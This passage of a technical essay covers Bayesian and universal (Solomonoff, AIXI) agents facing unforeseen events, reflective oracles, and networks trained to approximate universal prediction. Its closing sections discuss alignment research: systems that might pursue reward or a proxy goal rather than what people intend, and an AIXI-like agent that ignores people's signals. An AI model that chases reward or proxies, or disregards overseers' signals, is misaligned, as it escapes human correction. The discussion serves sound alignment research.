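Binmore's case for taking Savage's limit seriously starts from this shortage of computing power. Alice will examine likely events more thoroughly than barely possible ones. If one of the neglected events then happens, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may come to see the old possibilities differently too. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for second thoughts, since it assumes that she had already decided what she would believe if that event occurred. The axioms would require her to stick to her earlier opinions, but only for the sake of consistency, which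 doesn't make those opinions accurate. Physicists use both relativity and quantum theory, which conflict where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain. Binmore still recommends Bayesian methods for small worlds, including most of game theory, and for statistics where similar priors have worked before. He admits that nobody has a formal model of how Alice should divide her computing power.

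A decision can fail to fit a small world in several ways, and Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, distinguishes three:

- Under *ambiguity*, the agent can list the possible states of the world but cannot settle on one probability distribution over them. It may know that the source is a coin and have no grounds for choosing between Laplace's uniform prior and one that favours fair coins.
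- Under *option uncertainty*, the agent does not know what an action would lead to in a given state, as with a lever it has never pulled.
- Under *state space uncertainty*, the agent's list of states is incomplete, so something may happen that is not on it.

A Bayesian can try to turn ambiguity into ordinary uncertainty by putting a prior over the candidate priors, and can treat each possible effect of the lever as a separate hypothesis. Both methods require a list of candidates. They don't help when the list of states is incomplete, because the agent can't specify the missing states.

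### When Bayes' rule gives no answer

When percept $e$ follows history $h$ and action $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\nu$ by $\nu(e\mid ha)/\xi(e\mid ha)$, so a weight of zero stays zero. In the previous examples, such as Laplace's agent facing an alternating sequence, the agent at least kept making predictions, though poor ones.

The agent fails in a worse way when something happens that all its hypotheses rule out. Suppose the alphabet of the guessing game contains a third symbol, 2, to which every hypothesis of the rational agent always assigns probability zero. If a 2 appears, every $\nu(e\mid ha)$ is zero and so is the mixture $\xi(e\mid ha)$, so the formula divides zero by zero. Such a predictor would "go into a coma", in a phrase Sterkenburg borrows from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. The agent has no beliefs about the next round, so the instruction to maximise expected utility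 no longer determines what it should do.

### The catch-all hypothesis

One repair, which the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970, is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". If the catch-all gets weight $\varepsilon$, the agent's mixture becomes

$$\xi'=(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi_R+\varepsilon\,c,$$

where $c$ gives the probability of each sequence if the catch-all is true. The difficulty is that "none of the above" does not imply any particular $c$. Without one the agent cannot update, and once somebody supplies one the catch-all is just another specific hypothesis.

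Suppose the designers choose the $c$ that gives each of the three symbols probability 1/3 in every round. A coin shows 1 nine times in ten for a million rounds, and then a single 2 appears. The 2 eliminates every coin hypothesis, so the catch-all has probability one from then on, and the agent gives each symbol probability 1/3 in every later round. It has avoided the coma but lost everything it had learned. A better $c$ would give 2 a low probability and keep 0 and 1 in their earlier proportions. That is sensible, but the designers would then be guessing how the source behaves when no coin hypothesis is true, which was supposed to be unknown.

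The catch-all also does little to help an agent notice a missed pattern. In the two-symbol game, let $c$ be a fair coin with a prior weight of 1 per cent. After 1,000 symbols of 0101…, Laplace's mixture has a log loss of about 1,005 bits and the catch-all exactly 1,000, so the catch-all's probability rises to about 20 per cent. It would rise by the same amount after 1,000 random tosses with equal numbers of zeros and ones. The agent becomes somewhat more doubtful of its model, but not because it has detected the alternation, and it still gives the next symbol a probability of about one half.

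To decide whether to pull the lever, the agent also needs a number for what pulling it would be worth if none of its hypotheses were true.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The other repair leaves the old beliefs alone until the agent discovers a new possibility. The agent then shifts some probability to the new possibility but keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this rule in 2013. They called it reverse Bayesianism because it preserves those ratios when possibilities are added, as ordinary updating does when possibilities are removed.

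For example, an agent gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4, and then learns that 2 is possible. If it gives 2 a probability of 0.1, the rule sets the others at 0.54 and 0.36. If it gives 2 a probability of 0.5, they become 0.3 and 0.2. Both results preserve the 3 to 2 ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 0, but the agent guesses 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

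The agent probably should not always keep its old ratios, either. Perhaps it favoured 1 because the source looked like a coin it had seen before. A source that can print a 2 is not that coin, so the agent no longer has any reason for its ratio of 3 to 2. Binmore says more generally that Alice might reasonably reverse her opinion about which of two events is more likely when she changes her list of states, unless she had examined every possibility beforehand. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore most plausible when the discovery has no bearing on an agent's reasons for its old beliefs.

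Binmore's own proposal requires less of Alice: she keeps her probabilities for the old events and gives each new event only a lower and an upper bound. His example is an urn that contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. If she has probabilities only for "red" (1/3) and "not red" (2/3), then "white" lies inside "not red" and contains no old event except the impossible one, so its bounds are 0 and 2/3. She evaluates bets by an average of the two bounds. With equal weights, an arithmetic average gives 1/3, so she is indifferent between betting on red and on white, while a geometric average gives 0, so she strongly prefers red. Her old beliefs again don't determine which average she should use.

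### Does Solomonoff's class remove the problem?

Unlike the catch-all, each of the universal agent's hypotheses makes definite predictions. If the alphabet contains a 2, some programs print 2s, so every finite history has positive probability and the agent never has to divide by zero. Its prior also fixes in advance how it will respond to every finite history that can be written in its alphabet. In Savage's terms, the whole space of histories is a small world for the agent.

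An agent with limited computing power cannot do this. Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction makes this limit precise. Sterkenburg presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. The predictor should be reliable, meaning that its probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one in every computable environment, and it should itself be computable.

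No predictor is both computable and reliable on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence (0101… for Laplace's rule) in which the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2. A reliable predictor's probabilities for those symbols would have to approach 1.

This is consistent with the convergence theorem for mixtures. There are only countably many computable laws, so a mixture can give each of them positive weight, and that mixture is reliable. It follows that no program can compute it. The obstacle is that no program can list all the computable laws and nothing else. The same obstacle appears with functions on the whole numbers. If a program could list exactly the computable functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that have a value everywhere, then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be computable and have a value everywhere.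 But $g$ differs from each $f_n$ at $n$, so it would not be on the list.

A weaker requirement is that the predictor do about as well as any prediction algorithm. The mixture meets this requirement too, since its log loss exceeds that of any algorithm by at most a constant. But the mixture is not itself an algorithm, so this result does not show that a best algorithm exists.

### The price of semicomputability

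Levin's larger class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures, avoids this contradiction because it admits programs that may never finish. If $f_n(n)$ has no value, neither does $g(n)$. A program can list the whole class, and the class contains its own universal mixture. Solomonoff's prior over sequences therefore gives weight to itself as one of its hypotheses.

However, this applies only to the probabilities of whole sequences. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is the ratio $\xi_U(x1)/\xi_U(x)$. A program can approximate both numbers from below, but the ratio of the estimates may go up or down as they improve. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions from below.

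Suppose a program could reliably predict every computable sequence. Another program could then print ones until it confirmed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of ones is a computable sequence and the predictor is reliable. The second program then prints a 0 instead, goes back to printing ones until the next confirmation, prints another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but at infinitely many places the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability below 1/2, so it is not reliable.

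The predictor is only limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right prediction, but cannot determine how close any estimate is. Anyone who wants to use the prediction has to stop at some estimate. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can do this, the predictor still cannot be computed. Allowing all limit-computable predictors as competitors doesn't help either, because the original argument can be repeated with a device that determines which programs halt.

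Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. He also doubts that semimeasures are worth using once one has given up computability, because a plain mixture over the computable laws is also reliable and rests on a more natural assumption about the world. The universal agent can still serve as an ideal for comparison despite this criticism.

### Is computability itself an assumption?

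The universal agent assumes that some program can generate, or at least approximate, the law of its environment. Sterkenburg counts this as a restrictive assumption about the world, although a very broad one. Someone who accepts a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, on which nature only does what computers can do, will not find it restrictive, but Sterkenburg thinks that thesis is hard to evaluate.

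Some failures of the assumption do little harm. The universal agent can represent a fair coin because the coin's law is computable, even though a typical record of its tosses is not. If no program can compute a coin's bias, the agent gives that exact bias no weight. But Laplace's mixture is among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent's regret grows only like half the logarithm of the number of rounds, and its average error still tends to zero.

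Even an incomputable sequence may be easy to predict. Let symbol $n$ be 1 if the $n$th program halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program can compute the first $n$ symbols from $n$ and the number of ones among them, by running the first $n$ programs in parallel until that many have halted. These two numbers take roughly $2\log_2 n$ bits, so the universal agent makes about 40 wrong guesses in the first million rounds, plus smaller terms and a constant.

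The worst case is an adversary that knows the universal agent's predictions and always produces the symbol to which the agent assigns the lower probability. The agent then guesses wrongly in every round, with a log loss of at least one bit. No program can be this adversary. The universal agent's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, so a rational agent that a computer can run would hardly do better and would fail too.

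### Agents that predict each other

An adversary of this kind could be another agent of the same type rather than a demon. For example, two such agents could play a game in which each chooses 0 or 1 in every round. The first agent wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each sees the other's choice afterwards.

If the second agent is Laplace's, it treats its opponent as a coin and plays the opposite of whichever symbol the opponent has chosen more often, with ties going to 0. This rule is a short program. If it is 60 bits long, a universal opponent mispredicts it at most 60 times, and wins all the other rounds if it cares only about the current round. After a while, the universal agent's choices become 0101…, which Laplace's agent cannot distinguish from the tosses of a fair coin, so Laplace's agent, though rational, keeps expecting to win half the rounds while losing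 nearly all of them.

The rational agent's designers could add the hypothesis that the opponent alternates. That would change their agent's policy, and a rational opponent that could represent the old policy might not be able to represent the new one. If the opponent's designers then extended its class of hypotheses, its policy would change too, possibly to one outside the first agent's class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circularity as the core of the grain-of-truth problem. To avoid it, the designers need a class that already contains the best policies of agents that use that class.

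Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players of a repeated game all give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone. This condition is known to be hard to satisfy for large classes of opponents.

When AIXI's opponent is another AIXI agent, the true environment is generally outside Solomonoff's class of lower semicomputable environments, so AIXI gives it no weight. This is because AIXI chooses its actions by comparing values that depend on universal predictions, which no program can approximate from below. AIXI can learn to predict any agent that a computer can run, but it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict a copy of itself.

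### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI's model of the world also excludes AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The rational agent being compared with AIXI makes the same assumption, because its decision rule takes a maximum at every later action, which presumes that the agent will still be choosing then.

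The simplest remedy would be to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole string of actions and percepts, so that the agent treats its own actions as something the world's program might generate. The 2025 paper calls this agent joint AIXI. The agent's real actions do not come from a process in its hypothesis class, so the paper considers the worst case, in which the actions could be anything.

Its negative result concerns an almost trivial environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards falls to zero, while AIXI's ordinary mixture never gives them less than a fixed positive probability. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published the construction of this sequence in 2011. It uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the actions, much as Putnam's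 argument does.

The positive result needs only a small change, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities in every round so that they add up to one. The agent then learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, in the sense that its probability for the actual next percept tends to 1. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open question, though the paper describes this as unlikely. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that mislead it. The negative result shows that a proof of success cannot rely on the prior alone, but it does not show that the agent would fail in practice.

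### Reflective oracles

A more thorough solution gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee used for AIQI. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced these oracles in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also query it, will output 1 with probability greater than $p$.

This seems to lead to paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing a 1 exceeds 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query is therefore wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold $p$, which is 1/2 here. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability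 exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

The same trick defeats Putnam's argument, because with a reflective oracle a universal predictor can belong to the class it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether this predictor gives a probability above 1/2 that the next symbol is 1, and then prints the less likely symbol. This program is also in the class, so the predictor's probabilities must converge to the true ones. But if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the true probability is 0, and if it gives 1 a probability below 1/2, the true probability is 1. The predictor can therefore converge only if it eventually assigns exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers at random and the program behaves like a fair coin, so the predictor's probabilities are correct even though it cannot predict the symbols with certainty.

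Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that such a predictor can also learn part of an environment when it has no hypothesis about the rest. The paper considers partial rules, which give a lower and an upper bound for the probability of the next 1 after each history. For example, a rule may say that every even-numbered symbol repeats the one before it, and leave the odd-numbered symbols completely open. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's probability in round $t$ and the range the rule allows. If the bounds are computable and the true law respects them, then

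$$\mathbf E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and $C$ is a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the same bound that Solomonoff's theorem gives for a complete law of complexity $K$. The open part of the environment can be as complicated as one likes, even incomputable.

The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. In the example, both lose the same amount on the odd-numbered symbols, so the predictor can fall behind only on the even-numbered ones, and by dominance it falls behind by at most a constant. The comparison works because programs with the oracle can look up the predictor's forecasts, so the class contains this hypothesis. Programs in Solomonoff's original class can't do this, and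 Lattimore and his colleagues showed that the original predictor can fail to learn this rule.

Kusum's theorem comes closest to removing the need for a complete list of possibilities, since an agent can be ignorant of most of the world and still learn the part that follows a rule. The theorem covers only prediction. Infra-Bayesian decision rules address how an agent should act when its hypotheses leave part of the world open.

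No program can compute a reflective oracle. Some are limit computable, so a program can approach the oracle's answers, but it cannot determine when it is close. Putnam's argument applies again to any version that stops at a computable point. The oracle also assigns the probability of programs that never finish arbitrarily to the outputs 0 and 1, so that probability no longer reflects simplicity.

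### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a whole universe, a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent has to learn about itself as well as its surroundings, and it can give weight to universes in which it later departs from its present plan. The paper proves that, with a reflective oracle, a universe containing one or more of these agents belongs to their hypothesis class, so they have a grain of truth about themselves and one another.

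The paper proposes another oracle, which answers questions only about the universal predictor. Like Solomonoff's prior, it ignores programs that never finish. But all the agents must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it cannot plan exactly over an infinite future.

An agent that predicts its own actions can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as independent of its twin's will defect, while a self-predicting agent may reason that its twin will choose as it does, and cooperate. Two agents could therefore agree on every observation so far and still act differently, because one counts its own decision as evidence.

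A grain of truth guarantees good predictions but not good actions. The paper proves that groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds best to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes. An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead can fail even to learn the best response to its own beliefs. The paper uses a construction like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior to find a universal machine and a computable environment in which this happens. Lengthening the planning horizon over time avoids the problem.

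All of these agents have unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes this as the main limitation of reflective versions of AIXI, and notes that this makes it unclear how they would treat improvements to themselves. Faster hardware would be valuable to a physical agent, which can run short of memory or time, but an agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to want it.

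### Which surprises separate the agents

The table compares a computable rational agent with the ordinary universal agent, which has no oracle. It covers only prediction, since either agent may still fall into a trap.

| What happens | Rational agent | Universal agent |
|---|---|---|
| A computable pattern outside the rational agent's class | May never learn it | Learns it, with bounded regret |
| A symbol that the rational agent thought impossible | Has no defined next belief | Updates as usual |
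| An opponent that a computer can run, outside the rational agent's class | May mispredict it for ever | Learns to predict it |
| A law that no program can approximate | No general guarantee | No general guarantee, but never much worse than the rational agent in log loss |
| An opponent that is itself universal | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |
| A change to the agent's own decision-making | Plans as if it could not happen | Plans as if it could not happen |

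The universal agent can have an advantage over the rational agent when an event has no symbol in the alphabet, but it does not always. Suppose a fire breaks out near the machine that prints the symbols. If the heat makes the machine print every symbol twice, the universal agent will learn the doubling and the rational agent may not. If the fire leaves the symbols unchanged until it destroys the machine, the percepts contain no warning, so the universal agent's wider class of hypotheses gives it no evidence that the rational agent lacks.

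## Do agents that have been built resemble the universal agent?

No program can be universal in Solomonoff's sense, but one might still come close to the universal agent in the environments it meets. Researchers can measure how close only indirectly, by comparing the program's reward with the best achievable reward, or its predictions with those of an exact Bayesian predictor for a class small enough to handle.

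### MC-AIXI

The best-known early attempt is MC-AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, kept the form of AIXI's decision rule but replaced the mixture over all programs and the search through all possible futures, neither of which a computer can carry out.

The agent uses context trees in place of programs. It writes its history as a string of bits, and each hypothesis is a tree. Reading back from the most recent bit leads down the tree to a leaf, and each leaf has its own estimate of the probability that the next bit is a 1. In the guessing game, a tree that uses one earlier symbol is enough to predict 0101…, and a tree that uses two is enough for 0011…. A tree whose description takes $\Gamma$ bits gets weight $2^{-\Gamma}$, so simple trees start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes the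 exact mixture over all trees up to a chosen depth, and the computation it needs per round does not grow as the history gets longer.

MC-AIXI plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It samples futures from its mixture, takes more samples of actions that have looked good so far, and averages the rewards. This takes far less computation than a full search. In the largest game tested, a full search only four rounds deep would have to examine about $5\times10^{21}$ combinations of actions and observations. During learning, MC-AIXI sampled 500 futures per decision.

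Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games whose rules it had to learn from experience. The agent built its model while taking some actions at random. They then measured its average reward over 5,000 rounds without random actions. The last column of the table gives results for the same model with a simpler planner, which compares only the possible next actions and simulates random ones after that.

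| Game | Rounds of experience | Average reward, MC-AIXI | Average reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best possible average score in this version of rock-paper-scissors is 0.25 points per round, which MC-AIXI earned. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The agent should therefore play scissors until it loses to rock, which takes three rounds on average, and then play paper for a certain point. Scissors breaks even against random play, so this policy earns one point every four rounds on average. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against a perfect opponent.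 MC-AIXI reached that level too, but it needed five million rounds.

In Extended Tiger, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. Listening helps only while the agent is sitting, and it can open a door only after standing up. The simpler planner had the same model and still lost points on average, so good predictions alone did not produce good actions.

The largest game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best policy for this game, so nobody knows how far MC-AIXI was from optimal.

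The trees limit what MC-AIXI can learn. In Pacman they looked back at most 96 bits, and each round takes 26, so the agent's predictions could use less than four rounds of history. Similarly, a tree that looks back only 32 symbols never learns the schedule of the earlier source that switches between ones and zeros every 100 rounds. After 32 ones in a row, its prediction cannot depend on how long the run has lasted, so it settles on a probability of about 1 in 69 that the next symbol is a 0. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

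Their guarantees cover environments whose fixed law depends only on a limited stretch of recent history. To show that average reward approaches the best possible, they also assume the agent can recover from every mistake, and they admit that this argument is not completely rigorous. The agent needed random actions because fully Bayesian exploration takes too much computation over any realistic horizon.

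MC-AIXI is a rational agent with a fairly broad class of hypotheses. Its results show that such an agent can come close to the optimum in small environments without traps, but they are not direct evidence that MC-AIXI is close to AIXI, because how close AIXI comes to the optimum depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Networks that learn to predict

Most current AI systems contain no explicit list of hypotheses, but training can give a neural network something equivalent. Suppose the designers draw each training sequence from a source $\nu$, chosen at random with probability $w_\nu$, and train the network to reduce its log loss. On average, a predictor $\rho$ incurs $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ more bits of log loss per sequence than the mixture $\xi$ of these sources. This Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only if $\rho = \xi$. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict like a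 Bayesian whose prior is the training distribution, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. The network needs memory and parameters that can represent the mixture, and the training procedure must find those parameters.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested how closely real networks match this ideal when a coin's bias changes without warning. They trained several designs on sequences of 256 tosses, including Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. For two of the sources that generated the tosses, a computer can run the exact Bayesian predictor, which is related to the switching mixtures described earlier. One of these sources places changes by repeated halving. It puts a change at the midpoint with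 probability 1/2, then applies the same rule to each half, and so on. The other can divide the sequence into segments at any points.

The networks did very well on new sequences from the source they had trained on. With the second source, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly in every training run. With the halving source, some designs trained less reliably than others, but the best run of each design came close to the exact predictor, except for the simplest recurrent network, which was slightly worse.

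Genewein and colleagues then tested the networks on segments of random length. Networks trained on the second source performed almost exactly like the Bayesian predictor with the same prior, although that prior no longer fitted the data. Networks trained on the halving source did slightly better than their Bayesian counterpart, but the more closely a network had matched that predictor in the first test, the less robust the network seemed in the second. A well-trained network thus learns the prior's mistaken assumptions along with its useful ones.

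On sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, every design fell further behind the exact predictor as the length grew, though LSTMs held up best and no design collapsed. Longer sequences therefore weaken the network's agreement with the Bayesian agent, whereas with an unfamiliar source the network can still agree with a Bayesian agent that is itself doing worse.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied the same method to Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs for a universal machine with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and trained networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. If the limits on program length, running time, data and network size grew without bound, and training always succeeded, the network's predictions would converge to Solomonoff's. With fixed limits, the network is trained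 to approximate a computable mixture.

An exact comparison was possible only for sources built from context trees. The exact Bayesian predictor for these sources is context tree weighting, which MC-AIXI also uses. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched this predictor and the largest LSTM came very close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

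No exact comparison is possible for the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the universal predictor's log loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed redundant instructions, and calculated the loss of a predictor that gave the sequence only that program's prior probability. The universal predictor's loss can be no higher, because it adds the prior probability of every other program with the same output. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound, even though they were never given the programs.

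Beating a loose bound on the universal predictor's loss is weak evidence that a network performs close to the universal predictor. If the bound is 60 bits and the universal predictor would lose 20, a network that loses 50 beats the bound but is still 30 bits worse.

Networks trained only on random programs also did better than random guessing on the context-tree sources. The Transformers' accuracy rose slightly on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. This suggests that the networks had learned some generally useful patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the networks share Solomonoff's universality.

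*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for data of this kind. The learner would also keep a prior over the different distributions that universal machines can produce, and it is as incomputable as Solomonoff's.

### Small average errors and large rare ones

A network can come very close to the mixture on average and still fail badly in a particular environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how badly. Suppose the network's excess loss $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ is at most $\eta$ bits. If the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w_\mu$, the network's expected squared errors, summed over all rounds and both symbols, are at most about

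$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term is the same size as the exact mixture's bound, and the second comes from imperfect training. With $\eta=0.01$ and four equally likely environments, $\eta/w_\mu$ is only 0.04. If the environment has weight $2^{-50}$, the ratio is about $10^{13}$, so the guarantee is practically useless.

Li and Teng show that errors of this order are possible. For example, a network could predict exactly like the mixture except after an opening string that occurs in one training sequence in a million, when it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for 10,000 rounds. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss in one sequence out of a million, or 0.01 bits per sequence on average. But in a deterministic environment that always begins with the rare string, the network would make these coin-toss predictions for 10,000 rounds every time.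 A test on 10,000 ordinary sequences, the number that Genewein and colleagues used, would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the string.

Averaged over environments by their training weights, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. For the case in between, Li and Teng find that if a new distribution makes no environment more than $C$ times as likely as in training, the average error is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Moderate changes in the distribution add little error, but the error can be large in an environment that was almost absent from training.

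This matters for unforeseen scenarios because the exact mixture's main strength is that it recovers after a surprise. An imperfect copy has a much weaker guarantee of recovering from surprises that were rare in training. Li and Teng prove that such failures can occur, but leave open how often they occur in trained networks. They see their result as a reason to add training data for tasks that are important but rare.

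### Language models

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that this ability, called in-context learning, may be a sign that the model roughly approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Some informal evidence suggests that language models predict the output of random programs reasonably well without extra training, but it is too imprecise to show how close the approximation is.

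A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its implicit prior gives more weight to the patterns people produce. As Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, a universal machine need not give those patterns much weight. The mixture that a language model approximates is therefore probably quite different from Solomonoff's prior on any simple machine. This difference helps the model with most of what people want from it, but may hurt its performance in environments unlike anything in its training data.

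Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter, regard large-scale training on text as an approximation to universal prediction under limited resources in *From AGI to ASI*. Adding explicit planning would turn such a predictor into an agent like AIXI. They leave open how far current systems do this, or how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan implicitly. They list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. In their view, the arguments that present methods could lead to universal AI are neither complete nor conclusive.

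### Does training lead towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that announced its founding in July 2026, makes the stronger claim that agents which learn continually by reinforcement over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The announcement says that this claim needs more rigour. Its founders are unsure how closely the agents would converge and by what route, how limits on computing power would interact with a preference for simplicity, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve. One of them, Cole Wyeth, provisionally relies on the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

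A commenter on the announcement finds it plausible that one can define a sequence of reinforcement learners that converges to something like AIXI. However, the commenter sees little reason to believe that AI systems will follow such a sequence as developers train them by popular methods.

The objection is that AIXI treats reward as the thing to maximise, whereas developers use it as a signal to produce the behaviour they want and will change their methods if the signal stops working. According to the commenter, this explains why developers have settled on training on text followed by reinforcement learning on separate episodes. People can judge an episode fairly easily, and the training on text may make it easier to predict how a model will generalise. Developers would adopt longer horizons only if the signal still worked over them. The commenter thinks a better model is an assistance game,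 in which the agent must infer what a person wants from the signals that person gives.

Commercial pressure could weaken this objection, because developers want systems that handle long tasks and might accept a poorer signal to get them. But the objection still shows that a theorem about a sequence of ideal agents would not be enough. AIXI Labs would also have to show that developers' choices keep real systems on that sequence.

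### Reward as a target or as a shaping force

Even if the training methods did resemble AIXI's setting, a trained system might not pursue reward. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth discusses the alignment researcher Alex Turner's objection that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal. During training, an algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to high reward. The resulting system could pursue reward, or it could pursue something else that happened to coincide with reward during training.

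Wyeth accepts that present systems do not receive rewards while people use them. He expects this to change as developers run systems on longer tasks and keep training them along the way, perhaps with the rewards shown to the system directly. He then considers three ways in which a very capable system might still stop pursuing reward:

- After deployment, rewards no longer change the system's parameters as they did in training, and whatever it was optimising stops making sense.
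- The system comes to understand itself differently, for instance as a physical part of the world, and no longer cares about reward.
- The system always preferred a proxy, something that accompanied reward in training, and the two come apart when circumstances change.

Wyeth replies that training rewards the system across a very wide range of tasks and through several changes of setting. He argues that people worry about neural networks only because they generalise well, and that a system that generalises well should, in the long run, generalise somewhat like AIXI. A goal that changes when the calendar reaches a certain year resembles the "grue" hypothesis about emeralds, and Wyeth asks why the system's abilities wouldn't break too if its goals could break in that way. He takes the second and third possibilities less seriously than he used to, but he is not confident, and he does not think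 developers should proceed as if the problem were solved.

The reply is strongest against proxies that change at an arbitrary moment and weaker against simple ones. If a rising score on a screen accompanied reward in every training task, "raise the score" would be no more complicated than "get the reward", and a system that pursued the score would be just as competent. The training data would not distinguish the two goals, just as the symbols in the guessing game gave no information about the sealed button.

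An experiment could test whether training leads systems towards AIXI or whether reward only shapes their behaviour. Researchers could train systems on tasks where the score and the reward always agree, then make the two disagree and see which one each system follows. They would have to tell each system what now determines its reward. Otherwise, a system that wanted reward but was mistaken about its source, as AIXI can be under a bad prior, would behave just like one that wanted the score. If training leads towards AIXI, systems with broader training and longer horizons should follow the reward more often. If reward only shapes behaviour, what systems follow should depend on the details of their training, and more capable systems would not necessarily follow the reward more often.

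Wyeth's reply also implies that a system should usually become less competent when its goal suddenly changes. A system that pursued a different goal after an unusual prompt but remained just as skilful would be evidence against the reply.

The commenter on AIXI Labs's announcement asks for a different demonstration. It would start with systems trained on short episodes, lengthen their horizons step by step, and check at each step that they were getting better at assistance games. If a later system began to ignore people's signals as AIXI does, that would be evidence that ordinary training can produce this behaviour. The convergence claim would look much weaker if the systems kept responding to those signals as their horizons grew.

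## Goals written in the terms of one model of the world

AIXI's reward is part of what it perceives. Designers of a rational agent more often define utility over the states of its model, such as positions on a chessboard or the temperature of a greenhouse. The agent usually cannot observe the state $z$ directly, so it averages over the states that its history $h$ leaves possible:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(z).$$

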